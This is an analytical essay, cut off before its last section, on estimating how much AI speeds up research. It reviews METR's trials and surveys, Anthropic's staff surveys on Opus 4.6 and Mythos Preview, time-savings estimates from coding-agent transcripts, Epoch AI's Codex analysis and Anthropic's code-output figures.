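Random assignment lets these trials estimate AI's causal effect, which surveys and usage logs can't do. For early 2025, they support a speed uplift of about 1 or less for experts working in their own mature code. For late 2025, the estimates of 1.04 and 1.22 are probably too low, and the data don't provide a useful upper limit.

Both figures concern programming tasks, so they are only a first step in estimating a progress multiplier. If a speed uplift of 1.22 applied to everything a company's researchers do, research output would rise by 2% to 7% under the labour exponents that METR assumes in its simple takeoff model, 0.1 to 0.35. At 1.61, the top of the interval for returning developers, output would rise by 5% to 18%. A much larger multiplier would therefore require gains from the people and tasks that the trial missed, or a higher labour exponent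 than METR assumes.

Neither trial provides an automated task fraction. METR recorded whether developers could use AI and how long they took, but not how much of the work AI did in their place. In the first trial, developers used AI on about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and those tasks took longer than tasks done without it. A fraction based on use would therefore have been high even though AI saved no labour. The returning developers' 18% time saving would imply a fraction of 0.18 only if AI did 18% of the work, measured in hours, without human help and left the rest unchanged. Recordings from the first trial show developers writing less code and searching less, and instead spending time on prompts, waiting and review.

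The trials also did not cover research at AI companies. Some projects in the first trial were close to it, such as the machine learning libraries scikit-learn and Transformers, which Becker mentions in his conversation with McKenzie. But the developers in that trial were resolving well-defined issues, and their tasks excluded design discussions and reviewing other people's code. They also did not have to choose experiments or wait for chips. Engineers at AI companies presumably use AI more than most developers, and METR struggled to keep heavy AI users in its second trial. Anyone running a trial inside such a company would have to persuade engineers to work without AI on half of their tasks. Engineers would more readily accept a comparison between a new model and an older one, which Cunningham and colleagues propose.

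## Surveys of technical workers and AI company staff

Surveys avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial because respondents don't have to give up AI. They are also cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. However, respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial were bad at judging this even for tasks they had just timed. In surveys from early 2026, the typical reported gain from AI ranged from 1.4 to 4 times, depending on the question and who answered it.

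### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months and used coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

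METR mainly wanted to know how much more valuable people's work had become, because it considers this closer to what matters for AI progress than how fast they work. It defined value broadly, as whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Since that is harder to think about than time, METR asked for it in three ways:

- **Months:** how many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
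- **Copies:** if your team had to replace you with people just like you who had no AI, how many would it have to hire?
- **Fraction:** what fraction of the value of your work would you have delivered without AI?

The median answers to these questions implied that AI had multiplied the value of people's work by between 1.4 and 2. The median answer to a fourth question, about speed, was 3.

METR was surprised that the gap between the speed and value figures wasn't larger. It had expected a higher speed figure because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick to do. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the same work would have taken 3.9 weeks without it, even if the website hardly matters. METR thought such cases would be common. It suspects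 that respondents often think in terms of speed even when asked about value, which may be one reason the gap wasn't larger.

The answers to the three value questions also didn't relate to each other as METR had intended. Answers to the months and fraction questions differed noticeably, though they should imply the same uplift, because someone who would have needed two months without AI should have delivered about half the value in one month without it. METR also found no clear sign that the copies question produced the highest numbers, which it had expected because several people sharing one job lose time coordinating. The highest of the three medians is about 40% above the lowest, which gives an idea of how much wording alone can change the result.

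For one of the value questions, METR also asked about the past and the future. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, estimated 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents therefore expected uplift to keep growing but more slowly, by 25% in the second year compared with 54% in the first.

METR points out that the recalled 1.3 is close to the speedup that developers in its first trial believed they were getting around the same time. But those developers were wrong, and AI had probably not sped them up at all, so the agreement is evidence of what people believed in early 2025, not of how much AI helped them. The trend could still be roughly right if people exaggerate by the same factor at every date, since the factor would then cancel out, but nobody has tested whether they do.

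### Checks on the answers

METR gave respondents penalty points for answers that contradicted each other or could not be true, and dropped 10 of the original 359 respondents for having more than five points. METR describes the remaining responses as broadly consistent, with moderate correlations between the value questions. The filter was fairly lenient, and only about a third of respondents had no penalty points. By far the most common fault was giving shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Stricter or looser filters leave most of the main results unchanged, although the speed median can shift and very strict filters raise the forecast for 2027.

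METR checked whether the highest answers were wrong despite being consistent. Seven respondents had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. It was somewhat suspicious of two more, whose descriptions of their agents' abilities did not match its own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this increased quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

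METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. They may have corrected their estimates after learning how badly developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If so, the other groups' answers are too high, because most of them would not have made the same correction.

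Respondents also said what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer came to 29% of salary. If salaries matched the value of people's work, this would correspond to a value uplift of 1.4, since work without AI would be worth 71% as much (1 divided by 1.4). An uplift of 2 would justify giving up half. METR considers this weak evidence, mainly because employers, not employees, receive most of the extra value. Some people also offered more than their whole salary, and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location.

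Selection is a problem here too. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants, on average $200 each. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject a lot or hold unusual views. The sample probably contains too many enthusiasts, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. But METR's staff and their contacts responded at much higher rates, which would lower the average reported gain to the extent that the contacts share the staff's scepticism.

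Surveys have generally produced higher estimates of AI's effect on productivity than experiments, but METR says it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when AI was better. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual effects in the same people, its own first trial, where developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's median speed estimate of 3x by 1.5 gives 2x. That would still be a large gain, but the correction comes from 16 developers using much older tools.

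The value medians of 1.4 to 2 also nearly match the labour speedup of 1.33 to 2 that METR had assumed in January for its simple takeoff model. This is only mild support for the assumption, because both figures are based on people's impressions of how much AI helps, and most respondents did not work at AI companies.

### Early surveys inside AI companies

In late 2024, the AI 2027 forecasters asked researchers at frontier AI companies how much AI assistance was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI from after 2022. Four researchers took part, and their median answer was 1.15. Because the question was about the pace of research, the answers are much closer to a progress multiplier than people's estimates of their own productivity would be.

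This question was also harder to answer. The forecaster who ran the survey thought, based on the four respondents' other answers, that at least two of them had not understood the difference between speeding up researchers and speeding up progress, which would make their answers too high. The AI 2027 website listed a multiplier of only 1.05 for December 2024. Its team had reached that number mostly independently and thought the gap between it and the survey answers was reasonable, given the likely confusion and a slightly later baseline.

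The same forecaster predicted that people outside frontier companies would report larger speedups, since their work depends less on compute and more often involves small new projects. If so, METR's survey would overstate the uplift at AI companies even if every answer were accurate.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025. According to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20%. That account attributes the earlier figures to a separate survey. However, in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, evidently the questionnaire for this study, staff were asked to describe both their situation 12 months earlier and their current one. The increase from 20% to 50% therefore probably compares a recalled figure with a current estimate, like the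 rise from 1.3 to 2 in METR's survey.

The questionnaire also offered only coarse options. Most were 20 percentage points wide, and the highest was "more than 100% more done in the same time", so someone who got five times as much done would have chosen the same option as someone who got slightly more than twice as much done. An average of these answers depends on the number assigned to each option, and it will understate the heaviest users' gains if their answers are accurate.

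The most useful result for a takeoff model may be that 27% of the work that staff did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. If 60% of all work involved Claude, this extra work made up about 16% of the total. As a rough illustration, suppose these shares refer to output and people produced 1.5 times as much as they would have without AI. The extra work would then account for 0.24 of the 1.5, or about half of the reported gain of 0.5.

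Work that nobody would have done without AI is usually worth less than the time it would have taken a person, but it can still have value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other software uses Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of work would overstate their value, because Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

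### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to help decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards. One threshold in its safety policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated research tests for them to show that it fell below this threshold. According to the model's system card (a document describing how a company tested a model), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

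The main question was whether three months of work on better tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) would let Opus 4.6 take over an entry-level researcher's job. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

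Anthropic repeated this result in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR criticised the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objecting most strongly to the answer options. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answers as 16 who each saw a 1% chance. That difference is crucial to showing that a risk is very low.

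METR also thought the survey's wording might have led respondents towards the reassuring answer. Its title mentioned the safety level in question, and staff read at the top that the survey was one of the main inputs to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that Anthropic did not expect to see in the next three months. METR classed these as minor problems, along with the small sample.

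METR had similar concerns about the follow-up, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Based on the summaries it received, METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic contacted only those who had given the more alarming answers, so nobody would have noticed if some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

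One of the five did not directly answer the question after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the response as a no and told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different. METR said it would be more accurate to report 15 people who thought the chance was below 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

METR also doubts that staff can answer such a question accurately, given the misjudgements in its first trial. It is especially sceptical that people can judge what a model they have barely used could do with better tools. But the staff who know the model best may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic was aware of this trade-off and deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles, whereas its previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users.

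Even a reliable "no" to whether AI could fully replace a researcher would not have ruled out an enormous speedup in progress. METR notes that AI could run every experiment, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research.

In its system card, Anthropic had described the survey as an initial, qualitative measure and acknowledged that the case that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model. The company said it was in a "gray zone" and, as a precaution, published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count in its Risk Report and to specify that the question was only about "modest" improvements to scaffolding.

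Despite its objections, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that can commission an external review of the report had not done so.

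Anthropic asked 18 staff a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. One person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It also no longer used the survey as its main evidence, relying more on daily experience with the model, which it said did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

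Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 respondents had given Opus 4.6 at least an even chance, and 5 of 18 did so for Mythos Preview. The samples are too small to detect a moderate change, but it is odd that a much better model did not get a larger share. Staff may expect more of an entry-level researcher as models improve, or they may disagree about what the job involves. Either way, this question would be hard to use for tracking the automated task fraction over time.

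### The fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview

Productivity estimates, unlike estimates of replacement, rose sharply with Mythos Preview. The 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 had estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling). In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI.

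The system card reported only that staff estimates varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for publishing such a striking number without the question behind it, and for leaving unclear how far the company itself believed it. Redwood listed several things "productivity uplift" might refer to:

- how many times faster the whole staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it;
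- how many times larger the staff would have to be without AI;
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI does.

Redwood argued that these can differ greatly. For example, making everyone twice as fast is worth much more than doubling the staff, because a larger staff needs more coordination and cannot shorten steps that must happen in sequence. The first two definitions resemble METR's months and copies questions, applied to a whole company instead of one person. METR's respondents did not clearly distinguish between those questions, so people answering a vague question about productivity at Anthropic probably mixed up the two definitions as well.

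Redwood itself guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift under the first definition was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic later disclosed that it had asked employees in the poll to compare their output with and without AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude most projects that people take on only because AI makes them easy, and it brings the measure closer to uplift on old tasks, which under the usual assumptions is a lower bound on uplift in value. Taken literally, the poll therefore implies that AI had made the typical researcher's work at least four times as valuable.

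There are good reasons not to take it that literally. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count tasks they would not have done without AI. Even a project they would have done anyway can include plenty of these, such as extra charts or a dashboard. Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower". It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or possible biases, and it cites METR's research on overestimates. But it considers the overall claim plausible and says a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

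Anthropic also found that first impressions of Mythos Preview could be too generous. In the early weeks, staff claimed that the model had made several major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

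The fourfold figure is not directly comparable with the median value uplift of 2 that METR's respondents reported for the same month. Anthropic's staff used a model that was not publicly available, and they estimated output, which is closer to METR's speed question (median 3) than to its value questions. Either a better model or a sample drawn from the company that made it could account for the rest of the difference.

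### Questions about fractions and questions about multipliers

The survey questions concern either how much work AI can take over, which bears on an automated task fraction, or how much more people accomplish with AI, which bears on a progress multiplier. Hardly any of them measure either quantity directly.

| Question | Respondents | Answer | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does AI speed up algorithmic progress? | 4 researchers at frontier companies, late 2024 | 1.15 | Progress multiplier, for algorithms only |
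| How much more do you get done? | 132 Anthropic staff, 2025 | 1.5 | Multiplier, through researcher uplift |
| How much of your work involves AI? | 132 Anthropic staff, 2025 | 60% | Task fraction, counting any use |
| How much more productive are you with Opus 4.6? | 16 Anthropic staff, early 2026 | 2 | Multiplier, through researcher uplift |
| Could Opus 4.6 soon replace a junior researcher? | 16 Anthropic staff, early 2026 | 5 yes, 0 after follow-up | Task fraction, upper end only |
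| How much more valuable is your work? | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Multiplier, through researcher uplift |
| How much more do you produce with Mythos Preview? | 130 Anthropic staff, March 2026 | About 4 | Multiplier, through researcher uplift |
| Could Mythos Preview soon replace a junior researcher? | 18 Anthropic staff, 2026 | 5 yes | Task fraction, upper end only |

The replacement question has the advantage of a strict standard for automation, but it only distinguishes complete replacement from anything less. An AI that did 10% of a junior researcher's work and one that did 90% would both get a no. The answers therefore suggest that the automated fraction for this job is below 100%, but give almost no information about how far below. Even if an AI got a yes, the fraction for a whole company could be well under 100%, because senior researchers do different work.

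The share of work that involves AI has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when AI replaces little labour. Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire has a better question about the share of work that staff could "fully delegate" to Claude now and the share they expected to delegate in 12 months. This is close to the definition that many takeoff models need. However, the answer options are again 20 percentage points wide, so an increase from 2% to 18% would not show up. Staff would also have to judge whether Claude could do tasks they had never tried to delegate.

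Most of the answers about speedup multipliers are estimates of an individual's uplift. With METR's labour exponents (0.1 to 0.35), a researcher uplift of 1.4 to 2 would raise research output by only 3% to 27%. Anthropic makes a similar adjustment and estimates that even a fourfold uplift would less than double the speed of overall progress. Uncertainty about the exponent therefore matters at least as much as disagreement about whether uplift is 1.4 or 2.

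METR also points out that a survey of individuals can miss research that AI does on its own and gains from reorganising a company around AI. Neither is a major omission while people direct most of the work, but as AI takes over more of it, the remaining staff can report less from their own experience.

### Better questions

METR recommends that future surveys on replacement include an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also recommends that companies use neutral wording, survey more people, and report what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Individual percentages would also help with forecasting, because they could show the median rising from 5% to 30% between two models well before anyone answered yes.

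On productivity, METR mainly advises defining the question carefully and asking about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about gains among employees in general. These people have to decide whether AI tools are worth paying for and may be less biased than someone estimating their own output. METR doesn't test this in its survey, and managers could just as easily repeat what their teams tell them.

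Redwood Research likewise cares more about informed respondents than representative ones. It would prefer employees who understand the different notions of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, ideally interviewed by an outside organisation that asks the same questions at every company. The forecaster who surveyed the four researchers in 2024 similarly proposed asking people to explain how they got from a speedup of labour to a speedup of progress, and counting only answers that showed they understood the difference. Both approaches would reduce confusion, but people who follow AI forecasting closely may share the same assumptions, and surveying more of them would not correct for that.

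METR would also change its salary question so that the answers had consequences. Some participants would lose their AI tools for a month, and employers would say what keeping the tools was worth to them. This would bring back some of the difficulty of the randomized trials, since the people who depend most on AI would again have the strongest reason to refuse. METR also hopes to run the survey inside major AI companies, and to repeat it with the same participants to compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then.

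## Time savings estimated from coding agent transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, including the user's messages, the agent's actions and the code it changed. Researchers can study these transcripts without asking anyone to give up AI or remember how their work went. But a transcript doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI, so studies so far have used language models to estimate it.

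### METR's method

Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated a time savings factor, which is the time the work would have taken without AI divided by the time the person spent on it with AI.

Two language models produced the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then sorted the user's requests into successes and failures and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output.

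Deng told the judge to exclude work that existed only because of the agent. Failed and abandoned requests counted as zero, as did setting up agents and fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. If the agent wrote a long design document, only the time needed to arrive at the design counted. These rules lower the estimate, but they depend on the judge recognising failures, and it treated a user who moved on without complaint as satisfied.

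Deng estimated the time people spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was writing to several agents. Suppose an engineer gives instructions to three agents within one window, attends a meeting while they work, and sends a single reply afterwards. This counts as 20 minutes of human time. If the judge estimates that the results would have taken four hours by hand, the time savings factor is 12.

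Counting windows avoids a problem from METR's second trial, where developers struggled to say how long a task had taken when an agent ran in the background. But it is still a rough measure of attention, because a ten-second reply counts as ten minutes and ten minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing count as zero. The method therefore overstates time savings for people who do much of their checking outside Claude Code.

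### Results and the number of agents

Allowing for variation between days, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The central estimates for the seven people were as follows:

| Staff member | Main agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 | 5.1 |
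| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

People who ran more agents at once had higher factors. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours. The pattern roughly holds among the other six. However, the seven people also differ in other ways, such as how many hours they used Claude Code, and they are too few to separate the causes. METR does not claim that running more agents caused the savings, but it thinks its randomized trials may have understated AI's potential by having developers work on one issue at a time.

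Multiplying A's hours by A's factor gives about 130 hours of unassisted work per active day, or more than 16 eight-hour days. METR probably would not have paid 16 engineers to do that work. A's mean and median factors per session were fairly close, so a few outliers do not explain the figure. The highest factor was 196, for a session in which A typed two messages and the agent evaluated 23 knowledge graph tools. The judge estimated that this would take a human 785 minutes. That may be about right for the task as specified, but an engineer without AI might have looked at only three or four of the tools.

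### How accurate the judge is

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members had made estimates for 26 of their own sessions, and one had made estimates for eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation on a log scale was 0.83.

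METR notes that this is higher than the 0.67 that human developers scored in Anthropic's test, and much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.46 to 0.48. But Anthropic compared estimates with recorded working times, and Claude saw only each task's title and description. METR's judge read a shortened version of the whole session, and its estimates were compared only with staff estimates. Nobody did the 34 tasks by hand, so the judge and the staff could both be wrong in the same direction.

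The judge also gave a longer time than the human in most of the 34 cases. This bias will not average out over thousands of transcripts, as random errors largely would. Deng found further evidence of overestimation by asking several staff members, at the end of a day's work, how much faster Claude Code had made them. All their answers were below the judge's estimate for them, and most were below its 90% interval. The gap is striking because developers in METR's first trial had themselves overestimated AI's help, although METR's staff know about that trial and may be unusually cautious.

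Given these errors, Deng thinks the method can distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, but it cannot reliably tell 3x from 5x. That level of precision would help calibrate a takeoff model.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Even a perfect judge would probably overestimate productivity, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For the eight sessions judged from their pull requests, the staff member said 3.5 of the pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. By comparison, Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. If the 47% also applied to someone with a time savings factor of 4, and the extra work were worthless, the factor would fall to about 2.1. Some of the extra work is surely worth something, so the right correction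 is smaller.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) supports this with a survey of technical workers who use coding agents. They say much of that use is for working in unfamiliar code or technologies, exploring, or doing tasks they would have put off. Some say that writing prompts and checking the output can take more time than the agent saves.

Cunningham suggests testing the value of such tasks by adding a delay to each one, such as five minutes of filling in CAPTCHAs. If an engineer stops asking for extra charts when each takes five more minutes, the charts were worth very little, however long they would have taken to make by hand.

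Specialisation also inflates the factor. The judge estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, but staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would have finished sooner than that engineer. The judge also assesses each session separately, so it can count the same work twice when someone undoes the result of one session and starts again in another.

METR calls the bound "soft" because people who also used AI for writing or analysis outside Claude Code might save even more time there, and their overall productivity could then exceed the factor for coding. METR thinks this is unlikely for the seven people it studied.

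### From coding sessions to a whole day

Most people don't spend the whole day with a coding agent. In an example from METR, a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours at a time savings factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of coding and four of meetings, so uplift on the new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5.

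METR uses 2.5 as the total uplift, but the answer is different if the comparison starts from a day before AI. Suppose the old day had the same split of four hours and four hours. With AI, the coding would take one hour and the meetings still four, so uplift on the old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6. The two calculations are

$$\frac{4\times 4+4\times 1}{8}=2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8}{4/4+4/1}=1.6.$$

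Uplift in value should lie between them. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and meetings is 1, people keep the same split of time when coding gets faster, and the uplift in value is exactly 2.

However, transcripts only record how the researcher works with AI, so the division of their time before AI is an assumption. If they used to code for a fifth of the day and moved to half because AI made coding quicker, the uplift on their old tasks falls to 1.18.

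The same arithmetic substantially lowers METR's own results. Staff member D had the median factor of the seven, 3.9, but used Claude Code for only about two hours on an active day. If AI made no difference to the other six hours, D's uplift for the whole day was about 1.7 on the new tasks. For a day of old tasks with the same split of hours, it was about 1.2. Correcting for the judge's overestimates would lower both figures further.

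### Epoch AI's estimate for Codex

AI companies rarely publish their transcripts, but some of their code is public. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and studied 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Epoch divided the median estimate evenly over the days on which the contributor saved changes, then added up each person's hours for each day.

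| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day without help, so the growing share of days above that level suggests that AI is speeding these engineers up more than before. Epoch highlights the rise from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2% is only two days out of 101, so the last two quarters of 2025, at about 1%, are a better baseline and make the increase look larger.

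The level of the estimates is much less certain than the trend. The three models ranked pull requests in almost the same order, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were double the true values, the 8.2% would be the share of days with 12 or more hours of work, which an engineer could do without AI by working late. Timing is another source of error, because someone who works on a change for three days but saves it only on the last will seem to have done all the work that day.

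Epoch also gave its judges finished code instead of full transcripts, so METR's check against human estimates does not apply to them. In a test on 20 pull requests, giving the models more time to reason, and then more tools, barely changed their estimates. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate. Epoch treats the implied uplift as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

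Unlike transcripts, the repository includes all merged code, whether or not AI helped to write it. It still leaves out meetings, design discussions and failed attempts. Building Codex, a software product, is also different from researching better models. Even among these heavy users of AI, about 75% of the days in the latest quarter contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

### Multiplying a task share by a speedup

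Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) uses a similar ratio in its estimate for the whole economy. It sampled 100,000 chats and had Claude estimate how long each task took with and without AI. The average task would have taken an estimated 90 minutes without AI, and the estimated time saving was 80%, equivalent to a fivefold speedup.

They then matched the chats to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the gains by wages and by the time workers spend on each task. METR condenses the calculation into one line, in which 0.11 is the share of tasks for which people regularly use Claude:

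$$0.11\times\ln 5\approx 0.177,$$

which METR gives as roughly 17%. Strictly, this is the logarithm of the gain, and output itself would rise by about 19%. Spread over ten years, that matches the 1.8% a year in Tamkin and McCrory's study, which assumes that it will take a decade for everyone to adopt current AI.

The method uses a logarithm because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With the same inputs, an elasticity of zero would give a gain of 10%, and an elasticity of 2 would give 44%. The estimated gain depends just as much on the task share. In an earlier draft, Cunningham understood the study to use a share of about 25%, which would imply a gain of about 50%.

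METR objected that the fivefold speedup may not apply to all the work within an O*NET task. Suppose that before AI, people spent 11% of their working time on memos and reports, and a tenth of that on summarising existing documents. If Claude makes summarising five times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, it saves less than 1% of their working time.

People may then write many more summaries, until these take up most of the time they spend on memos. The chats would show a fivefold speedup for nearly everything in the category, which would still take 11% of the working week. The gain in value could be tiny if the extra summaries hardly matter, and nothing in the data would show this. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues considered a range of elasticities in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, but as METR points out, they still assumed the same speedup for everything within an O*NET task.

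Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their estimates of time savings may be too high because Claude cannot see the time people spend checking or finishing its work after the chat. They also note that randomized trials mostly found smaller savings, with results ranging from a 56% saving to a slowdown.

### What transcripts could add about task fractions

Transcripts may be more useful for estimating how much work AI does on its own than for estimating productivity. They show what the user asked for and how often a person had to step in, so a researcher could apply a strict definition of automation to each task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports such figures for the company's own coding agents. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for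 tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The automated task fraction depends on how much work people delegate to agents as well as how often the agents succeed. If agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive and researchers delegate half of all such tasks, AI does 23% of them. If researchers delegate a tenth, AI does less than 5%. The success rate can also change when the models don't, since staff may give agents a different mix of tasks over time. OpenAI warned about this, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

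Sorting agent activity by type of work also doesn't show how many hours people spend planning without an agent. Anthropic had a model classify Claude Code sessions into nine kinds, and it labelled 14% of the sessions as planning or exploring. The classification seems sound, since automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research and found that high-level planning was rare.

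That work is missing because a transcript exists only when someone has used AI. Transcripts therefore leave out meetings, reading, choosing experiments and coding by hand, as well as tasks that people don't give the agent because they expect it to fail. For this reason, METR warns that a high success rate in transcripts does not indicate how well AI would do on the tasks people never give it.

A company could fill part of the gap by having staff log their whole working week, including time spent without AI, and matching the logs to the transcripts. This would give the share of current work that AI does. The company would also need a list of tasks from before AI, with the hours each one took, to estimate AI's share of the work people did then, which is the natural basis for a takeoff model.

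## Inferring researcher uplift from Anthropic's code output

Surveys and transcripts both rely on a guess about how work would have gone without AI. Code records don't require that guess, because a company can compare its engineers' current output with their output before coding agents existed. The difficulty is working out how much the extra code adds to research.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code into the shared codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Output per engineer had reached 2.5 times the baseline by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The company describes the baseline period variously as 2021 to 2025, 2021 to 2024, and 2024 alone. The last two give the same baseline because output per engineer stayed flat through 2024.

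The eightfold figure is a mean, which Anthropic calculates by dividing all merged code by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months. A few people running many agents could therefore account for much of the increase, even though Anthropic attributes it to the "typical" engineer.

Anthropic also reports that its records attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The records have gaps, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generate automatically, so people typed less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but these include scripts and experimental code.

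### Why the share of code is not a task fraction

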